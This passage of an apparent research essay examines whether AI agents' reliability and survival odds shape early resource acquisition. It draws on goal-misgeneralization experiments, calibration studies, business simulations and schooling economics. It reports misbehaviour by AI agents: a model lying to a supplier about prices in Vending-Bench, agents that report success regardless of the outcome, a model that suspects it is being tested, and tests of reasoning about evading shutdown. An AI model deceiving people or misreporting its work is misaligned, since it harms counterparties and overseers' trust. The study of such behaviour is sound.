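A mixture of easy and hard tasks can create such a habit. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones, and two thirds of its training tasks are easy. The fixed-cost investment gains 0.15 on an easy task and loses 0.15 on a hard one. If the agent can't tell the two kinds of task apart, the average gain is 0.05, so training encourages the investment on both. Someone who observed only the hard tasks would see the agent invest despite failing 70 percent of the time.

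Experiments with simple game-playing agents have produced habits of this kind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a maze in which an agent earns a reward for opening chests, each of which requires a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

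The training rewards could hardly have prevented this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the intended goal in a similar maze with a goal that also values keys for their own sake. In most layouts with 3 keys and 10 chests, both goals lead to roughly the same behaviour, and the agent eventually opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the second goal usually leads to long detours.

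The length of training runs can have a similar effect. In a game from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collect apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. One agent was trained on 25-step runs, in which monsters were always present. In 200-step runs, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained at that length. An agent trained on 100-step runs, which sometimes continued after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200 steps. The extra shield collecting therefore depended on whether training had included time without monsters.

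Habits can also survive later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then trained most of them again to reach another. In new mazes, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when those features played no part in the second stage. If the same happens in language models, a habit of acquiring resources could persist after it stopped earning reward, and so could a habit of restraint learned while the agent was unreliable.

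The evidence from language models is more limited and points the other way. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of training. They gave each version the same 76 prompts about behaviours such as evading shutdown, hacking and deception, and a second language model judged whether the answers showed the corresponding reasoning. The share of answers that did was 25 percent before preference training and reinforcement learning, 46 percent at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 12 percent at the end. The share should have kept rising if training on final outcomes steadily built a general drive for power and resources.

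That result is only weak evidence against the objection. The answers were text, so no version of the model had anything to acquire or lose. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers at the peak, though on 88 percent for the final version. The reinforcement learning used problems with automatically checkable answers, which probably offered few chances to benefit from acquiring anything. An agent trained on long tasks, where extra compute or access often helps, would have far more opportunity to develop the habit.

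## Whether agents know their own chance of success

An agent that plans ahead discounts a later benefit by the failure rate it expects, which may differ from its actual one. Suppose an agent completes 30 percent of its tasks but expects to complete 75 percent. For a benefit that arrives at the end of a task, it will accept a return of 1.33 times what it invests, when it needs 3.33 times to break even on average. If completing the task would double what it invests, it expects to gain 50 percent but loses 40 percent on average.

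This error does no harm when the reward comes only at the end and the only downside of investing is extra steps, because reliability then cancels out of the decision. When the investment prevents errors, overconfidence makes the agent invest too little. The tool in Case 3, which halves the error rate for a fixed deduction of 0.1, is worth 0.08 to an agent that is 99 percent reliable per step. If that agent believed it was 99.9 percent reliable, it would expect to lose 0.06 and would not acquire the tool. An overconfident agent is therefore too willing to acquire resources that help only if it succeeds, and too reluctant to acquire backups and checks.

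### Predictions before starting

An agent's predictions are *calibrated* if its average confidence matches its success rate. They have good *discrimination* if the agent gives higher chances of success to the tasks it completes than to those it fails. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

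In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Most models were better than chance at telling apart the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

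Longer tasks give similar results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before each attempt, a second copy of the same model explored the code, without running it, and estimated the chance of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three open models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. The newest experiment, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. Of the conjectures it chose, 87 were clearly stated and still open, and it settled 9 of those.

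| Model | Tasks | Predicted success | Actual success | Return it would demand | Return it should demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 70% | 35% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 64% | 27% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 99% | 22% | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line | 86% | 73% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Tmax-9B | Command line | 77% | 55% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
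| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line | 80% | 42% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% | 1.6 | 9.7 |

The last row probably exaggerates how overconfident the model is in general, because choosing problems with high estimates tends to pick out those whose estimates are too high. But an agent that chooses its own projects would face the same selection bias.

On the command-line tasks, actual success rates range from 42 to 73 percent, but predicted rates range only from 77 to 86 percent. On one task in a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, but Qwen3.5-9B never did. If these models planned using their own predictions, the least reliable model would require almost the same return as the most reliable one.

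### Predictions during a run

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected predictions to improve, since a run gives an agent evidence about how it is doing. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

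Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of the model read the record of the run so far, and found the opposite trend in average confidence.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After seeing the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

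Three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident and would have required a return of 5.9 instead of 3.7. Its growing doubt did little to predict failure, because confidence fell by about the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. The doubt disappeared once the model saw a finished and plausible-looking solution. Asking it to look for bugs before giving its final estimate lowered that estimate from 61 to 47 percent.

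Agents may get better at telling which runs will succeed only at the end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through a run and 0.85 at the end. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In the web-browsing benchmark BrowseComp, 87 percent of runs included at least one abandoned line of search, and confidence in an abandoned line is weak evidence about the final answer. An agent therefore has to decide whether to acquire resources early when its predictions are least informative.

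Agents also misjudge what they have already done. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks and sometimes undid a completed part of the work. As runs went on, the models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate, but they increasingly overestimated their current progress and often missed the setbacks. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that almost always reported success on business software tasks, whether or not its solution was correct. An agent that misjudges its progress may put resources into a run that has already failed.

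### Why telling tasks apart matters more

Near an agent's time horizon, much of the risk depends on which task it has, so the agent needs to know more than its average success rate, which would be enough if every task carried the same risk. The table uses the earlier example of an agent that always completes a third of its tasks, completes another third half the time and always fails the rest. This agent can make the fixed-cost investment from Case 1, which breaks even at a 60 percent chance of success.

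| Agent's estimates for the three types of task | Types on which it invests | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% (calibrated, can't tell them apart) | None | 0 |
| 75%, 75%, 75% (overconfident, can't tell them apart) | All | −0.05 |
| 100%, 75%, 50% (overconfident, ranks them correctly) | The first two | +0.05 |
| 100%, 50%, 0% (calibrated, ranks them correctly) | The first | +0.07 |

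The third agent is as overconfident on average as the second, but it does better than the first, which is perfectly calibrated. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ordering. Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its finished work, which reduced their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a correction rescales the estimates but can't improve their order.

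The conjecture experiment shows how much a good ranking can be worth. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's AUROC was 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance, and 5 of the other 70. Suppose it could invest one unit in each problem and get back five if it succeeded. Investing in all 87 would lose 42 units, while investing only in the top 17 would gain 3. With so few successes, that gain could easily have been a small loss, but the ranking would still have prevented most of the 42-unit loss.

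Training can improve both qualities. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at each step of a text-based household game, and rewarded it when its confidence matched the eventual outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that success was rare, since its average confidence dropped from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. But its AUROC at the first step also rose, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

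Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines. The trained model was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but showed no clear improvement at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In a second game, it did improve at the latter during the first few steps. For early investment, recognising which tasks it will fail is more useful whenever the task largely determines the outcome.

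### Whether choices follow predictions

A stated probability affects early investment only if the agent acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts to write code. A model earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. This is equivalent to staking one dollar to get two back, so the required return is 2 and a contract is worth accepting if the chance of success is above 50 percent. Each model could solve half of the tasks, and it saw the result of each contract it accepted before the next offer.

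Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures. The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they became only slightly better at telling which ones they would succeed at.

The models' choices were consistent with their stated estimates. Each model accepted nearly all contracts above some level of confidence and declined nearly all those below it. The models were also risk-averse, which offset part of their overconfidence. But the set-up favoured this result, because the prompt told models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and each model wrote down its estimate immediately before deciding.

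The link was much weaker in other experiments. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or skip exam questions, with a point for a correct answer and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong one. At a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above 91 percent confidence. GPT-5-mini's average confidence on the hardest set of questions was 67 percent, but it and the other models kept answering almost every question as the penalties rose. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. They lost far fewer points when the choice to answer or skip was made for them by applying the correct threshold to their stated confidence.

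Evidence of failure during a run doesn't reliably change behaviour either. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that had silently stopped working. The agents whose judgments were recorded called its results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Even after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on only 7 percent of questions or fewer. Three smaller models that were shown a running count of useless results did not stop in response to it. Claude Sonnet 5, however, partly responded to the evidence without prompting.

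In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in GPT-5.5 on command-line tasks that they had made impossible or contradictory. The model identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but it also gave up for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26.

Barkan and colleagues showed models their own results one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues counted a tool's failures. Neither experiment gave an agent its measured success rate as a number, so we don't know whether an accurate figure would lead an agent to decline an early investment. The exam results suggest the figure might have little effect unless the surrounding software also enforced the decision.

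### How mistaken estimates shift the threshold

If an agent does act on its estimates, overconfidence leads it to invest in resources before it is reliable enough, and underconfidence leads it to wait too long. Suppose an agent can make the fixed-cost investment at the start of an eight-hour task and gets the benefit at the end. On the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, it should invest once its 50 percent horizon reaches about 13 hours, which gives it a 60 percent chance of success. If it overestimates its chances by 35 percentage points, as GPT-5.2-Codex did before starting, it will invest from a horizon of about two hours, when it succeeds only a quarter of the time. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that is about ten months too early. If it underestimates its chances by 10 points, as Claude Opus 4.5 did late in its runs, it will wait for a horizon of about 23 hours, which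 is roughly three months too late.

These dates assume that the error stays the same size as agents improve. If predictions instead stay near 80 percent while actual success rises from 42 to 73 percent, as roughly happened across the three command-line models, the agent would make this investment throughout. Its behaviour would not change when its reliability passed the 60 percent threshold.

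## Evidence on whether better survival odds raise early investment

No one appears to have published an experiment that changes an AI agent's chance of failing partway through a task and measures how much the agent invests early. Such an experiment would keep the model, task and payoffs fixed and vary only the risk.

The closest evidence is a side experiment by Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) in *CEO-Bench*, a simulation in which an agent runs a software company for 500 days. They shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. No model finished with more than the $1 million it started with. An agent that invested nothing would have lost only its running costs, so the models may have kept paying for things that couldn't pay off in time. They may also have run the company badly. The published results give cash balances but not early spending,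 so they can't distinguish these explanations. A fixed end date, like a turn limit in training, also differs from a risk of failure because it doesn't threaten investments that pay off before it.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Several simulations let agents spend early for a later benefit, and economists have studied how people's schooling responds to their chances of living longer.

### Simulated businesses

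In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a start-up that does technical work for clients. The table compares these simulations with CEO-Bench.

| Simulation | Starting money | Length | Best result | Early investments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | 1 year | $15,515, average for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Stock, better suppliers |
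| YC-Bench | $200,000 | 1 year | $1.27 million, average for Claude Opus 4.6 | Trust with particular clients |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | 500 days | $12.6 million, best run of Claude Fable 5 | Product development, advertising, market research |

#### Vending machines

Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested the first version of the vending simulation in *Vending-Bench*. Runs went off course with no clear link to when the model's context window (the text it can read at once) filled up. In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent couldn't stock its machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed and then complained about unauthorised fees.

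*Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to *Vending-Bench*, ends a run early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. It also adds suppliers that overcharge or go out of business. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices, both of which are mainly matters of execution. Models still have plenty of room to improve, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

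The chance of failing has little bearing on whether to buy stock, because stock sells quickly. If the risk of failure is constant over time, an agent with a 50 percent chance of lasting the year has a 97 percent chance of lasting the next two weeks. Stock that sells within two weeks therefore needs to return only 1.03 times its cost.

A cheap supplier is a longer-lasting asset, and agents sometimes get one dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda. On day 6 it told a rival supplier it was paying $1.00, and the rival matched the false price. The lie took one email and could have lowered costs for the rest of the year, so even a high risk of failing partway would have done little to deter it.

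Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised that it was being tested, suspected that suppliers' closures were set-ups, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. This looks like the caution of an agent that expects to lose its investment, but the risk it anticipated came from the suppliers and the test, not from its own mistakes.

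#### Building trust with clients

YC-Bench is more informative because its main early investment pays off over months. Completing a client's task builds trust, which reduces the work in that client's later tasks by up to half and unlocks better-paid ones. It also slightly lowers trust with every other client, so an agent that specialises gives up some opportunities with the rest. About a third of the clients are adversarial. They add work after the agent accepts a task, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet, and a missed deadline costs the agent 35 percent of the advertised reward.

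Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each ended with more than $1 million on average. He et al. found that the top models concentrated on one or two clients early and pulled away from the other models after about 60 days. None of the nine runs by these three models ended in bankruptcy, while half of the 24 runs by eight weaker models did.

The models that survived most often also invested earliest, as the argument from unreliability predicts. But the investment probably helped them survive, as with the error-reducing tool in Case 3, because an agent whose tasks require half as much work misses fewer deadlines and can more easily cover its growing payroll.

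The top models also executed better. They accepted adversarial clients' tasks at a quarter of the rate of the next best model and kept more careful notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one task at a time but accepted four on the next turn, and it went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Grok 4.20 noted that its money would last only another month. With six days of money left, it accepted a task from a client for whom it had never completed a task. On every turn, the simulation gave agents an estimate of how long their money would last, so Grok had this information but did not act on it.

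#### Spending heavily at the start

In CEO-Bench, spending often comes weeks before the revenue it generates. During Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent paid for development, advertising and computing capacity, but the run ended with $12.6 million. Claude Opus 4.7 began cutting costs and protecting its cash early, and its best run ended with about $71,000. The stronger of these two models invested more, but agents that invested and earned more were not generally safer.

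| Model | Runs that went bankrupt | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $44,000 |

The three models that made a profit went bankrupt in four of their nine runs. The three that never went bankrupt finished with less than 40 percent of their starting money. Across these six models, higher survival goes with lower earnings. One likely reason is that early spending uses up the cash that keeps the company alive, so investing itself raises the hazard. (Each model had only three runs, all with the same random seed, so its bankruptcy rate is very uncertain.)

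Heavy early spending was nevertheless worthwhile in this simulation. Chen and colleagues also tested a fixed rule, with no language model, that spent $6,200 a day on development from the start and began advertising on day 20, after about $120,000 of development spending. It ended with $15.8 million, more than any of the models. The rule was the best of 24 versions tried on the same random seed, so its result overstates how well it would usually do, but it did beat versions that spent much less. In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for every restocking visit, four of five agents also did worse than a fixed stock-control rule. Agents in these simulations could earn more by executing a simple plan well, whatever their odds of survival.

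### Why comparing models can't isolate reliability

A model that makes fewer mistakes is usually also better at planning. In the first weeks of CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weaker models. If a stronger model invests earlier than a weaker one, comparing them can't show whether the cause was better survival odds or better foresight.

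Low spending can have other causes too. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had three models start five real businesses each, and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 lost an average of $203 and made 11 sales, while Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 and made one. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, but it also refused to accept websites' terms of service. This restraint may be unrelated to its chances of success, and 77 hours left little time for any investment to pay off.

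Some experiments change performance while keeping the model the same. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in standard coding harnesses, both took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. A study by He and colleagues varied how many past turns a model could see. Going from 20 to 30 turns raised GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds by 123 percent but made GPT-5.4 do worse. These changes may have affected planning as well as reliability, and neither paper reports their effect on early investment. Chen and colleagues have released the full record of every agent's actions, so other researchers could measure early spending without rerunning the simulation.

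A cleaner experiment would add a risk that the agent can't influence. Suppose the company in CEO-Bench had a 5 percent chance of closing in each of ten weeks, and the agent's score was the cash it held at closure or at the end. The company would have a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten weeks, so money spent at the start for a benefit after ten weeks would have to bring in 1.67 times as much to break even on average. The $374,000 that Claude Fable 5 used up in its first month would have to bring in about $625,000. Researchers could run the same model with and without this risk and compare its early spending. Telling the agent about the risk would test whether it responds through planning, while training it under the risk without telling it would test whether reinforcement learning produces the response by itself.

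Construction games would also suit this design. In the open-ended mode of the *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025), agents write programs to gather resources, build factories and work through a technology tree, and the game has no natural end. In one example layout, the raw materials alone are worth 224 points, and the 40 plastic bars that the factory makes each minute bring the score to 352. The agent has to build the machines first, and they then add value for as long as the game continues, so a random chance of interruption would reduce their expected value.

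### Schooling and life expectancy

Economists have come closer to isolating the effect of survival odds by studying people. Education takes years and pays off over a working life, so a longer working life raises its return. The standard source for this mechanism is Yoram Ben-Porath's 1967 model. Comparisons between countries give mixed results. Slides by Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney list two studies that found a large effect of life expectancy on education and one that found none. Countries where people live longer also differ in many other ways, which makes the effect of life expectancy hard to isolate, and comparisons between stronger and weaker AI models have the same problem.

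*Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* (Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, 2009), the study presented in those slides, examines a sudden change in Sri Lanka, where women's risk of dying from pregnancy or childbirth fell by 70 percent between 1946 and 1953. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney compared education before and after the change, between districts where deaths fell a lot and districts where they fell less, and between girls and boys, according to their description quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist. Boys served as a control group because they faced most of the same local changes but gained nothing directly from safer childbirth.

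In their 2008 working paper, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found that girls' life expectancy at age 15 rose by 4.1 percent, their literacy by 2.5 percent and their years of education by 4.0 percent. In the published version, they estimate that each extra year of life expectancy raised literacy by 0.7 percentage points and schooling by 0.11 years, or about 3 percent. Safer childbirth did not make girls healthier while they were at school, so better health can't explain why they studied longer. Comparisons between AI models don't separate the effect of expected survival from the effects of other differences in this way.

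Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied families with Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder of the nervous system. Symptoms usually begin between the mid-30s and mid-40s, and life expectancy is around 60, according to Chicago magazine. Among people who started with the same risk of having the mutation, those who turned out to have it completed less education and less job training. The estimated elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10 percent shorter life expectancy goes with roughly 10 percent lower attendance. In a 2012 version, Oster and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.40 for *completing* college.

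People whose symptoms began between the ages of 15 and 18 were much less likely to finish college than those without symptoms by 30, but the disease can affect education directly, by making it harder to study, as well as by shortening life. The Sri Lankan study avoids this problem, and its figures imply that schooling rose roughly in proportion to life expectancy.

#### Hazan's objection

In 2009, the economist Moshe Hazan objected that Ben-Porath's mechanism works only if people who live longer also work more hours over their lives. Successive generations of American men lived and studied longer, yet their expected lifetime working hours fell. Hazan concluded that the mechanism could not explain the long rise in schooling.

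Matteo Cervellati and Uwe Sunde replied in 2013 that an increase in lifetime hours is neither necessary nor sufficient for better survival to increase schooling. The choice of schooling depends on how its benefits compare with its costs, and better survival during the working years raises the benefits. The made-up figures below show how this can happen. They leave out interest and count a year's pay as the cost of an extra year at school.

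| | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being alive in each of 40 working years | 60% | 90% |
| Hours worked per year | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Expected lifetime hours | 72,000 | 68,400 |
| Cost of an extra year at school, in hours of pay | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Benefit if that year raises hourly pay by 3%, in hours of pay | 2,160 | 2,052 |

Lifetime hours fall by 5 percent, yet the extra year at school changes from a loss to a gain. This is because better survival raises the benefit of schooling without raising its cost, while a shorter working year lowers both.

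Hazan's evidence also concerns changes over more than a century, during which much else about work changed. It limits how far longer lives can explain the historical rise in schooling. It doesn't contradict the findings of the Sri Lanka and Huntington's disease studies, which compare people living at about the same time.

### Applying the schooling evidence to agents

The timing of the risk matters for both students and agents. In Sri Lanka, the risk that fell came after school but before most of the years in which people benefit from their education. A fall in infant deaths would have raised life expectancy at birth without giving a ten-year-old any new reason to study. Likewise, an agent that makes fewer mistakes in its first five steps has no new reason to acquire machines at step 10.

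Hazan's objection also has a parallel for AI agents, because more reliable agents may get less use out of what they acquire. The extra machines in the earlier example took 60 minutes to acquire and saved 90. If the chance of reaching the benefit rises from 61 to 95 percent but faster work cuts the saving to 60 minutes, the expected saving rises only from 55 minutes to 57, which is still less than the time needed to acquire the machines. They become worth acquiring if the agent also learns to get them in 40 minutes. As in Cervellati and Sunde's reply, the result depends on how much the investment requires as well as how much it returns.

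The size of the human response is a poor guide to what agents will do. Female life expectancy at age 15 rose by about 4 percent in Sri Lanka. Increasing an agent's reliability per step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises its chance of finishing 100 steps from 37 to 90 percent. An elasticity estimated from a change as small as Sri Lanka's may not hold for one this large.

People also know that they will die and plan around it, while agents often misjudge their own chance of success. But people can misjudge their odds too. According to NBER Digest's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), people at risk of Huntington's disease who had not taken the genetic test greatly underestimated their chance of having it. They could learn more from a test or from their symptoms, though, and the schooling results suggest that many people did change their plans. An agent may have no comparable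 source of information during a run. Still, an agent that ignored its odds when told them might have learned to respond to them in training.
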